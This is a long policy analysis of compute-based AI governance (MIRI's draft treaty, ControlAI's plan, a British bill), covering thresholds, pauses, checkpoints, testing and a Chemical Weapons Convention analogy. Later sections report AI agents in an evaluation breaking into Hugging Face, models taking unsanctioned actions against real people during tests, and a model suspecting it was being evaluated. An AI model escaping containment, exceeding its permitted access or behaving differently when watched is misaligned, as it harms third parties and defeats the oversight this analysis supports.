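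A government would be unwise to count on 11 years. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, 10,000 times below the top of the free band. Epoch AI calculates that the same results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year at 10^23, which would give the treaty under six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that a lasting limit on computation could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

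### Fixed caps, falling caps and limits on research

Under a fixed cap, the most capable model that anyone may legally train improves every year, so the cap can delay a dangerous model but can't permanently prevent one unless progress stops. With a fixed licence threshold, more developers also cross it each year as computation gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. ControlAI's regulator would therefore have more applications to read each year, while some dangerous models fell below its threshold.

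A cap could hold capability steady if it fell by the same factor *g* each year. At a factor of 3, MIRI's cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the top of the free band from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20. Sixteen chips would then reach the top of the free band in about six and a half hours. To keep the original margin of a week, the treaty would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips from 16 to less than one, so inspectors would have to track every H100 in the world. They would next have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do and think it would be wrong to try.

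The authority would also have to know how fast to lower the cap. If it assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true figure was 6, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, but regulators could react only to methods they had heard about.

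Cheaper hardware makes detection harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If better methods also cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, training that costs $10 million today would cost about $170,000 in three years. At a factor of 6, it would cost about $21,000, which many private individuals could afford.

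The remaining option is to slow progress by restricting research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. The restrictions would have to be very effective. For a run in MIRI's free band to stay below the level of today's cap for 20 years, *g* could be no more than about 1.26, which is a gain of 26% a year, compared with 200% for a factor of 3.

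MIRI's draft deals with algorithmic progress more consistently than ControlAI's plan because it restricts human researchers. ControlAI would let people keep inventing and publishing more efficient methods, so the capabilities achievable below its compute thresholds would grow as fast as people could improve those methods. Barnett warns that rules aimed at people would be far less effective once AI could do the research, as it already partly does.

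### Where the models of 2026 fall

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that many used considerably less and that the figures include post-training.

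These models used at most a tenth of the training compute that Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 allows. His rules would also count the computation behind any model that supplied training data. That could raise the totals, but few are likely to rise tenfold. The ceiling would therefore have allowed AI that was already speeding up AI research. Models above 10^25 would have needed a training licence under ControlAI's plan and would be subject to the pause in the American bill. MIRI's cap would very probably have banned all of them.

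However, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is less of a safeguard than this suggests. Suppose that one of these models used 10^26 FLOP and was already too dangerous to build. The cap is 100 times lower, so developers could legally train an equally capable model after 4.2 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after 2.6 years if it fell by a factor of 6. If the model had used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the wait would be 2.7 or 1.7 years.

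backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because secret projects might need far less than their designers had assumed. For the moment this goes too far. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a secret project would need nearly 12,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a data centre of that size. But after two years of progress at a factor of 6, about 320 chips would be enough, and they are much less confident of finding those.

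The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest, and that the danger depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's next large training run, which the company has put off until January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the run would exceed Aguirre's ceiling, though better methods would bring an equally capable model under it within three to five months.

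### What a count of training compute leaves out

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training. Later training usually took about 1% as much, and counting it would require regulators to measure again each time somebody adjusted a model. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute.

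Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, has since made post-training much more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A cap that counted only pre-training would miss such differences in capability, and Kaplan warns that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards riskier amounts of reinforcement learning.

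Aguirre counts post-training compute towards a model's total, while MIRI sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. MIRI's limit is strict for the largest existing models and lenient for smaller ones. A developer that used the usual 1% of training compute to post-train a 10^26 FLOP model would use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% is only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval but would be well within the limit. ControlAI would handle post-training through its application licence.

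Distillation leaves another gap. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the computation. If that ratio held for modern models, somebody could copy most of the ability of a 3 × 10^23 FLOP model inside MIRI's free band, with no inspector involved. Aguirre would count the larger model's computation too. That is a better rule, but it is hard to enforce when the larger model is a public chatbot and the small one is on a private computer.

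Distillation doesn't normally produce a model better than its teacher, so it does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones. It therefore weakens the lower boundaries, which decide who needs a licence, more than it weakens a cap. Distillation would be a particular problem for MIRI's treaty, which lets people keep using models trained before it took effect. Those models could serve as teachers, and the models of late 2026 would be much better teachers than those of 2025.

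Developers can also use more computation when they run a finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the main example. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model.

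Aguirre's limit on speed applies to running a model, but it is too high to affect most uses. The customer records that ControlAI would require might show who was using a lot of computation, but not what for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may be an early sign that their plan relies too heavily on training limits. Barnett offers a partial defence, which is that a model that is dangerous only when it runs on a huge number of chips has to run in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. This wouldn't help with a model that was dangerous on a few chips, and Barnett notes that a model can need 10,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

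OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pre-training loss. This would partly account for more efficient training methods, which lower a model's loss and so bring it closer to the limit. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and companies measure it on different data. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and the share of AI research that AI does. These are better guides to danger, but a developer can't calculate them when it applies to start training.

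### Which facts would save or sink a compute boundary

The most important unknown is how fast small training runs would improve if nobody were allowed to build large ones. If the yearly improvement fell to a factor of about 1.3, MIRI's thresholds could stay unchanged for nearly 20 years. If it stayed at a factor of 6, the thresholds would need drastic cuts within three years, and the limit on unmonitored chips would soon be impossible to enforce. Past trends can't settle this, because the size of training runs has never been capped.

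A cap's margin for error also depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need with current methods. If automated AI research takes at least 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 leaves some margin. If it takes 10^25 or less, the cap leaves very little, and Aguirre's ceiling offers no protection. AI companies could largely settle how much is needed by telling regulators how much computation each model used and how well it did at research tasks. Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper limit for most of its models but no figure for any individual model.

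Compute boundaries would also fail if a small model could become dangerous through cheap post-training, distillation or a longer running time. To check for this, a government could have a secure laboratory train models at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP each year with the best methods available, give them every improvement that an outsider could afford, and test them for the forbidden abilities. If the smaller model improved little from year to year, the government could leave the free band unchanged. If it began to match the previous year's larger model, a compute threshold would work for only a few more years.

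## When licensed training below the cap crosses a tripwire

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so some training runs well under a cap will still produce a forbidden ability. Suppose a company is training a general model to manage computer networks. The company's 250 H100 chips together perform 10^17 useful operations a second, so the planned 5 × 10^23 FLOP will take 58 days. On day 29 an evaluator tests a checkpoint and finds that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

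MIRI's draft treaty would have licensed this run, which is half the size of the treaty's cap. ControlAI's plan requires a training licence only for runs at least twenty times larger, and the British bill has no licences. All three would give somebody the power to stop the company, but somebody would first have to notice the problem.

### Who would find the ability

Under MIRI's draft, the company's government must hand over checkpoints whenever the technical agency asks. Scher and colleagues set no timetable for these requests and leave the details of monitoring to an annex that still has to be written. Article XIII also lets the agency test models from declared runs, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, but doesn't oblige it to. An agency with hundreds of runs to watch could leave this one untested until it was finished. Writing the test dates into the approval would be safer.

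ControlAI expects its regulator to monitor development through the licensing process, so nobody would be watching a run too small to need a training licence. The data centre's records could show the regulator that the company had rented the chips, but not what the model could do. AISI tests leading AI systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It probably wouldn't test a smaller company's half-finished model, so the company itself would have to discover that the model had crossed a tripwire.

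The British bill lets the Home Secretary prescribe test methods, and the results would count as evidence that a dangerous skill had improved. Inspectors could test the model too. But the precautions that ControlAI makes compulsory cover how developers choose data, reward behaviour and manage related abilities, not testing during training. A court judging recklessness would have to consider whether a developer had ignored worrying test results, so a careless company might decide it was safer not to test. The Home Secretary should therefore make regular testing one of the precautions.

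### Who would stop the run

None of the three regimes would stop the run automatically. ControlAI's general brief comes closest, because it makes the model illegal as soon as it is *able* to get into outside systems, but the chips would keep running until the company switched them off or the regulator's board ordered a shutdown. In an emergency, a data centre or a developer could "be called upon to shutdown the model", according to the plan as quoted by a reader of Miotti and colleagues' summary.

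In MIRI's draft, the technical agency can pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft doesn't list any, so this is a tripwire only in a loose sense. The open wording would let the agency act on an ability nobody had thought of, or on a model that had started deceiving its evaluators. However, the company couldn't know in advance what would count as worrisome, and the agency's officials would have to defend each order as a judgement call. If the draft listed a few abilities that trigger an immediate pause and kept the general power for everything else, pauses for the listed abilities would be quicker and harder to dispute.

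The British bill requires more deliberation. Before issuing an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how a halt would affect the company's lawful work and whether a milder measure would do. This might take officials several days, and the model would keep training in the meantime. To speed this up, the bill requires the government to prepare plans for such a case and rehearse them every six months.

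A separate proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would let a minister order whole data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. Alex Sobel proposed it as a change to a cybersecurity bill. A shutdown would stop the training run within minutes, along with the work of every other customer in the building. The government may prefer powers of this kind. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government wouldn't support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

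### How one government could undo a halt

Under MIRI's draft, a training run can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector both approve it in writing, but any one member of the Executive Council can overturn an order to pause it, because Article III gives each member a veto over the technical agency's decisions. If the company is American, the United States could veto the pause by itself. The run could then continue, since Article IV gives neither inspector the power to withdraw the approval they both signed before it began.

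Article III could be read more narrowly, because elsewhere it describes the veto as applying to the agency's "recommendations", which might not include an order to a company. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the agency's decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". That supports the broader reading and suggests that a pause would take effect at once and last until a council member vetoed it.

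China could also use its veto to keep the run paused after the agency decided it was safe to resume. Either government can reverse the agency's decision, whether it is to pause or to resume. The draft is unbalanced only when a government wants to protect its own company from a pause, which is also when a pause is most likely to matter.

An American veto would leave China with poor options. China could raise a formal dispute, which the United States would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer with an explanation within five days. The dispute would then go to the Executive Council, which can't find a violation unless the United States agrees. The treaty allows sabotage or military action only against work that violates it, and an approved run below the cap arguably doesn't. China could argue that continuing the run would "materially advance toward ASI", which Article I forbids. A frightened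 government might adopt this strained reading because it had no peaceful way to restore the pause.

Either government could also undo an emergency cut to the cap by withholding its approval. If the agency's Director-General decided that the finding was urgent and lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, larger runs would have to stop, but the old cap would return after thirty days unless both governments had approved the change. The draft doesn't forbid the Director-General from announcing the same cut again on day 31, and one government couldn't dismiss the Director-General without the other's agreement. But a treaty that depended on repeated emergency cuts would be fragile, and the government that objected could try to veto each one.

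Better drafting would make a restriction easy to impose and hard to remove. Article IV could say that no member may veto a pause and that the run may resume only after both inspectors have signed again. Article III could keep an emergency cut in force until both governments agree to reverse it or the agency completes a review, with a deadline of perhaps six months.

China or the United States could then keep the other's companies waiting for political reasons. But the change would add little to their power, because each government can already stop any run in the licensed band by refusing to approve it at the start, and only the agency could order a pause. The agency should also have to show both governments its evidence and retest the model by a fixed date, which would make a political refusal easier to recognise.

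### What happens to the weights

The halt stops the model from improving, but the company still has the file containing it, and the model can still break into computer networks if someone runs it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, measures aimed at training become less relevant and governments need to focus on how people run it.

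The regimes would treat the saved checkpoints very differently:

| What the company wants to do | MIRI's draft | ControlAI's general brief | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the day-29 checkpoint | Nothing forbids it | Illegal | Allowed unless an order forbids it |
| Publish or sell it | Nothing forbids it | Illegal to deploy | Allowed unless an order forbids it |
| Keep a copy | Allowed | Until the regulator deletes it | Allowed, and an order can require it |
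| Resume from the day-20 checkpoint | Depends on the wording of the pause | Legal only with a safety case | Allowed unless an order forbids it |

MIRI's draft has this gap because a pause order applies to training, and running a finished or half-finished model isn't training. The company could start running the checkpoint the next morning. It could also retrain it with just under 10^22 FLOP, because the draft exempts runs of that size from the agency's oversight. That would take its chips about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to prevent anyone from building a model that is dangerous to run, but the pause clause is for cases where prevention has failed, so it should cover the weights too.

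The company's earlier checkpoints matter too. Suppose the model from day 20 can't yet break into networks but would be able to after nine more days of training. Like Iran's stock of enriched uranium, it would keep its owner close to what the rules forbid. If the regulator deleted only the day-29 checkpoint, the company could recreate it by repeating those nine days with the same data and settings.

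The British bill deals with partly trained models most explicitly. If a company is convicted of developing superintelligence or helping to, the court must order it to forfeit the relevant weights, data and backups, and must normally have them destroyed. But forfeiture covers only items used in or produced by the development of a superintelligence. A company convicted of improving a model's hacking skill could argue that its model was nowhere near a superintelligence, so the court had no power to take it. ControlAI could prevent this argument by extending forfeiture to any model that has a forbidden skill.

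Before a conviction, the Home Secretary could send the company a preservation notice, which forbids it to delete or change the model. This would protect evidence but leave the dangerous model on the company's servers. An emergency direction could require better security, since it can include any step the Home Secretary considers necessary and proportionate. ControlAI's general brief, by contrast, would let the regulator delete the systems of a developer that breaks a prohibition. The American version of the brief mentions only shutting models down.

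Deleting the checkpoints immediately would usually be a mistake, because investigators would need them to work out when the ability appeared and whether the data, the training method or the size of the run produced it. A regulator could seal one encrypted copy of each checkpoint in a secure facility, delete all the others and decide within a few months whether to destroy the sealed copies. Immediate deletion would make more sense if theft from the facility were likely, or if the weights were dangerous even to study.

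### Fault and the effect on other companies

The company has kept to the terms of its approval, so under MIRI's draft it has done nothing wrong unless inspectors find that it used an unapproved training method. Under ControlAI's general brief, it could lose its licences for crossing the tripwire, since the brief makes no exception for accidents. Under the British bill, an emergency direction implies no fault, but the same test result could help prosecutors prove recklessness if the company had been careless.

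A fair rule would encourage companies to keep looking for dangerous abilities by protecting a developer that tested on schedule, stopped at once and reported the result within a day or so. It would not protect anything the developer did after the discovery. The British bill is suitably strict about that. It treats each day an illegal activity continues as a new offence, and lets the court add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

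Other companies may be close to the same discovery. MIRI's draft lets the technical agency pause a "class of training runs" but doesn't define a class. Grouping runs by size might stop a harmless model for reading X-rays, while grouping them by exact training method might miss a rival company whose method differed only slightly. The agency could reasonably start by pausing training of all general models above about 10^23 FLOP that use similar methods, then release runs as investigators learn more. It could also remove a method from its list of approved techniques to keep it out of new runs.

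The Home Secretary would find it harder to act against several people or companies at once, because an emergency direction applies to a named person or company and must state the evidence for it. If twenty British companies used the same method, the government might need twenty directions. Stricter precautions would cover them all, but the Home Secretary would first have to give Parliament a revised assessment of the risks.

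None of the drafts requires anyone to warn other developers when a training run crosses a tripwire. The agency in MIRI's draft may share detailed findings with governments or the public if its head thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, which is a high bar for a routine safety warning. Airlines hear about a fault found in one aircraft because others may have it too. AI developers could receive a similar notice that names the capability and roughly how much computation the training used, but leaves out the training method so that nobody could copy it.

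### Who must show what before training resumes

Under MIRI's draft, the run stays paused until the technical agency "deems it safe". The draft sets no deadline, doesn't specify what evidence the agency needs and gives the company no right of appeal. If new tests were inconclusive, the company would have to keep waiting, so in practice it would bear the burden of proof.

Under the British bill, by contrast, training could resume if the government did nothing, because the emergency direction would expire within six months. Inconclusive tests might still justify a renewal, because the Home Secretary needs only a reasonable belief that the skill is near a dangerous level. But the Home Secretary would have to choose to renew the direction and defend that choice to Parliament.

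ControlAI's plan would require a safety case. The company could try to remove the ability by going back to the day-20 checkpoint and retraining the model without the data that taught it about network attacks. It would then have to show that the new version couldn't carry out such attacks or, under the looser wording, that it wouldn't.

A British company might struggle to make its case because it couldn't see the evidence. Inspectors can bar it from watching their tests or from keeping the detailed results, and the Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions. The company might learn only that its model was too good at hacking, with no way to check whether the inspectors had made a mistake. An independent expert with security clearance could examine the full results on the company's behalf.

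The developer should have to show that resuming training is safe, because it has the model and can run experiments on it. In return, the regulator should have to state in advance which results would be good enough, and retest the model within a fixed time.

### How well tests detect a crossing

Passing a test of a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into a realistic network without help can clearly do so under those conditions, but a model may fail because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Scher and colleagues expect that someone could discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better, so they want the technical agency to track such discoveries. A model that failed the test in March could therefore pass it in September with the same weights.

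Tests during training are especially likely to miss capabilities. A half-trained model usually hasn't had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail tasks that the finished model would manage. Evaluators could give a copy of the checkpoint a short round of that training before testing it, but this would take time and computation and make the copy more dangerous than the original.

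Tests can also overstate what a model does in practice. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, though models already scored well on programming tests. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a reason to compare test scores with real work. For example, a practice network may have no staff who notice an intruder and respond, so the imaginary model might do less well against a bank.

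One way to handle this uncertainty is to act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. A tripwire set this way takes effect earlier than one that requires proof of a dangerous ability, but it will also catch more harmless models. That trade-off is worthwhile if the response is better security and stricter filters, which Anthropic could add while still selling the model. The choice is harder when the response is to halt an entire class of training runs.

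Clean results are becoming harder to trust. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and it concerns tests of behaviour more than tests of capability. But evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

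This affects the decision to resume training more than the decision to halt it. Something the model did can justify a halt, but to resume, the company must show that the retrained model lacks the ability or will never use it. If a clean test is weak evidence, the company will need other kinds, such as an analysis of the model's internal workings or proof that the relevant data was missing from its training.

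### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined it.

MIRI's cap could have prevented the incident by stopping OpenAI from training the models. Training them very probably took more than 10^24 FLOP, since OpenAI's much weaker gpt-oss-120B took five times that. But if OpenAI had trained them before the treaty took effect, the cap would not have applied to them. The pause clause covers only training runs, so it would not have applied during the evaluation either, unless the agents were also being trained.

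ControlAI's general brief would have made the models illegal once they were able to get into outside systems. To enforce this, a regulator would have needed an earlier test that revealed the ability. The American version of the brief forbids only an actual escape, so the violation would have occurred when the agents left their test environment, too late for a regulator to prevent the attack. The regulator could then have shut the models down and investigated OpenAI.

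The British bill wouldn't have applied to an evaluation that OpenAI carried out entirely abroad. If the evaluation had taken place in London, the Home Secretary could have issued an emergency direction beforehand, given good reason to think the models' hacking skill was near a dangerous level. Otherwise the evaluation would probably have been legal, because measuring a skill is different from trying to improve it.

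If the evaluation was the first test to reveal the danger, a tripwire would have come too late. The most useful safeguard would have been a licence condition on how developers contain the models they test, and it would have to cover government laboratories too. During cybersecurity tests that AISI (2026) ran the same month, models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests, though they caused no real-world harm. A regime that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more occasions for such accidents, so its testing rules need to be at least as strict as its training rules.

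Courts may decide who was at fault for the attack before any of these regimes exists. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, developers will have a strong financial reason to improve containment, but a lawsuit can't halt a model before it does harm.

### Whether the cap was too high

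The hypothetical model became dangerous after 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the cap in MIRI's draft. This could mean that the cap was too high, because it was supposed to keep developers well away from dangerous abilities. It could also mean that the regime worked, because the licence gave evaluators access to the model and they caught the problem before anyone released it.

Scher and colleagues lean towards changing the limits, since they want the thresholds revised in light of test results from the licensed band. That makes sense, because if a cap allows dangerous models, evaluators have to catch every one.

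But cutting the cap after every crossing would severely restrict licensed training. To stay ten times below the level at which this model became dangerous, the cap would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That would almost eliminate the licensed band, which begins at 10^22, and stop much of the safety research that depends on it. The cut might also be unnecessary. If dangerous runs are rare, most flagged runs may be safe, so the test result could be a false alarm. Or the company might have used unusual data that no other developer had.

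If one company's honest report of a crossing lowers the cap for everyone, its competitors will want it to keep quiet, and its own government may pressure the evaluators. But a regulator that treats every crossing it discovers as a success might not ask how many it has missed.

A temporary cut is reasonable after a single confirmed crossing, because a few months' delay costs little compared with a second dangerous model. A permanent decision needs a record of many runs. Suppose evaluators test 200 licensed runs in a year:

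| What they find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Six crossings by different developers with different methods, all above 2 × 10^23 FLOP | The cap is too high |
| Six crossings, all with the same new training method | The agency should withdraw approval for the method and can leave the cap alone |
| Six crossings, two of which came to light only after people were using the models | The tests miss too much, and the cap should fall until they improve |
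| No crossings | Very little, because up to 1.5% of such runs could still be dangerous, or more if the tests miss some |

For each crossing, the record would need the amount of computation, the training method, the type of data, the date of the last clean test and whether a second test confirmed the result. It should also include runs that crossed no tripwire, because without them nobody could tell whether six crossings by large runs meant that such runs were especially dangerous or only that evaluators had tested more of them. If crossings occurred at lower levels of computation each year, the likely cause would be better algorithms, and the cap would have to keep falling.

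Missed crossings are the hardest to count, but two teams of evaluators could estimate them by testing the same models separately. Suppose one team finds eight dangerous models and the other finds six, including four that the first team also found. The first team caught four of the second team's six, so it probably catches about two-thirds of all dangerous models, which would put the total at about twelve. Together the teams have found ten, so about two have probably been missed by both. The true number would be higher if the teams tended to miss the same models, so they should use different kinds of tests. MIRI's technical agency could start such a record with the declarations and checkpoints it would already be entitled to collect, provided that it tested runs that looked harmless as well as suspicious ones.

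## The Chemical Weapons Convention as a template

The imaginary network model gained a forbidden ability even though its training stayed well below the compute cap. Chemical weapons law faces a similar gap, because ordinary industrial chemicals can be used as weapons and no list of poisons is complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, therefore combines a broad prohibition with lists and numerical limits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply.

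### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

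The test of types and quantities lets inspectors check more than the owner's word. A town's waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an air force that kept the same amount in cylinders adapted for dropping from helicopters could not plausibly claim that purpose.

A permitted purpose can also become a loophole. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died from its effects. Members argued for years about whether the exception for law enforcement covered such gases, and decided in 2021 that it didn't. An AI law with an exception for defensive cybersecurity research would probably cause a similar argument.

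### The three schedules

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and where inspectors make routine visits. According to the official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The main quantities are yearly amounts for a single site, except for the one-tonne ceiling:

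| Group | Examples | Members must declare | Routine inspections begin | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any production for protective purposes; otherwise production of 100 g or more | At any declared facility | One tonne per country, for all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| Schedule 2: not made in large commercial quantities | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol (an ingredient of mustard gas) | Above 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals or 1 tonne of ingredients | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively | No trade with non-members |
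| Schedule 3: may be made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Non-member buyers must certify a permitted use |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | None |

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are close to a default prohibition. A country may hold them only for research, medicine or protection, and may not acquire more than a tonne in any year. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Like MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips, the vessel limit restricts how quickly someone could produce a forbidden amount.

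Under Schedules 2 and 3, the middle tiers of the convention, a company reports what it makes but doesn't need permission in advance. Inspectors may visit to check, with 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 site. MIRI and ControlAI would both require a licence in their own middle tiers.

Factories that make unlisted organic chemicals must also report, because their versatile equipment could make something more dangerous, according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016). Data centres are similarly versatile, which supports the case for ControlAI's compute licence.

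Members have also relaxed a rule that was too strict. Anyone sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad had to give 30 days' notice, even for a few milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. Since 1999, the notice period has not applied to medical shipments of 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less. A similar exemption could spare small university training runs from waiting for two governments' inspectors.

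### Chlorine and Novichok

Chlorine is on none of the schedules, although armies used it in the First World War. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year, so routine inspections of everyone who stores it would be impractical. The industrial rules for unscheduled chemicals cover only organic ones, so a chlorine factory has nothing to declare under them, however much it produces.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Attacks with chlorine began the next year. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria could legally own chlorine for water treatment, but using it to kill people made it a chemical weapon. If the convention had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, Syria could have argued that the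 attack didn't break it.

The Novichok nerve agents were missing from the schedules because Soviet chemists had developed them in secret and their structures fell outside the families of chemicals that the negotiators listed. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, disclosed the programme in 1992 and published formulas in 2008, but members still didn't add them. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. The agent later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

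In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of Novichok agents, and Russia made a separate proposal. Members agreed in November 2019 to add three families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first time they had amended the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal.

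The general purpose criterion always prohibited making Novichok agents as weapons, but the routine industrial rules for them were very lenient until June 2020. Because the agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, a factory would have had to report one only if it made more than 30 tonnes a year. In June 2020 the agents were added to Schedule 1, which limits each country to a combined total of one tonne of the chemicals it lists.

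### The same gap in AI rules

Suppose somebody trains a model with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which MIRI's licensed band begins. Sixteen H100s could do this in less than four days. The model turns out to be able to break into well-defended computer networks without help.

MIRI's draft doesn't cover this model, much as the schedules don't list chlorine. Nobody had to report the training run, the compute thresholds don't forbid the resulting model, and it falls far short of the draft's definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's general brief does cover it, because it bans systems that can get into outside computers, however little computation went into them. That ban serves the same purpose as the convention's general purpose criterion, with the compute thresholds in the role of the schedules.

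The thresholds are still necessary because a general rule doesn't tell inspectors where to look. The OPCW can't search every building that contains bleach, and an AI regulator can't test every small model. But a regulator with only thresholds might have no power to act on a dangerous model that fell below them.

Syria also shows that the general rule can do little by itself. It made the chlorine attacks illegal but gave no warning of them, because nobody was monitoring ordinary chlorine. The OPCW had to reconstruct the attacks from victims, witnesses and fragments of cylinders. That kind of investigation would come too late if a small model could do irreversible damage.

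AI regulators have one advantage over chemical weapons regulators, because evaluators can test whether a model can hack before anyone uses it to do harm. It is hard to prove before an attack that someone intends to use chlorine as a weapon. A ban on the ability itself doesn't require proof of intent, but it also applies to people with good intentions.

### How the convention has performed

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reports that eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it. According to Chemistry World, the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed that no declared stockpiles remained. The work was finished 16 years after the convention's original deadline.

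Declarations can be incomplete. The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, less than six months before the Salisbury attack. The OPCW was also never able to confirm that the Assad government's declaration was complete. An AI treaty could have the same problem if inspectors verified every chip on a country's register but missed an undeclared data centre.

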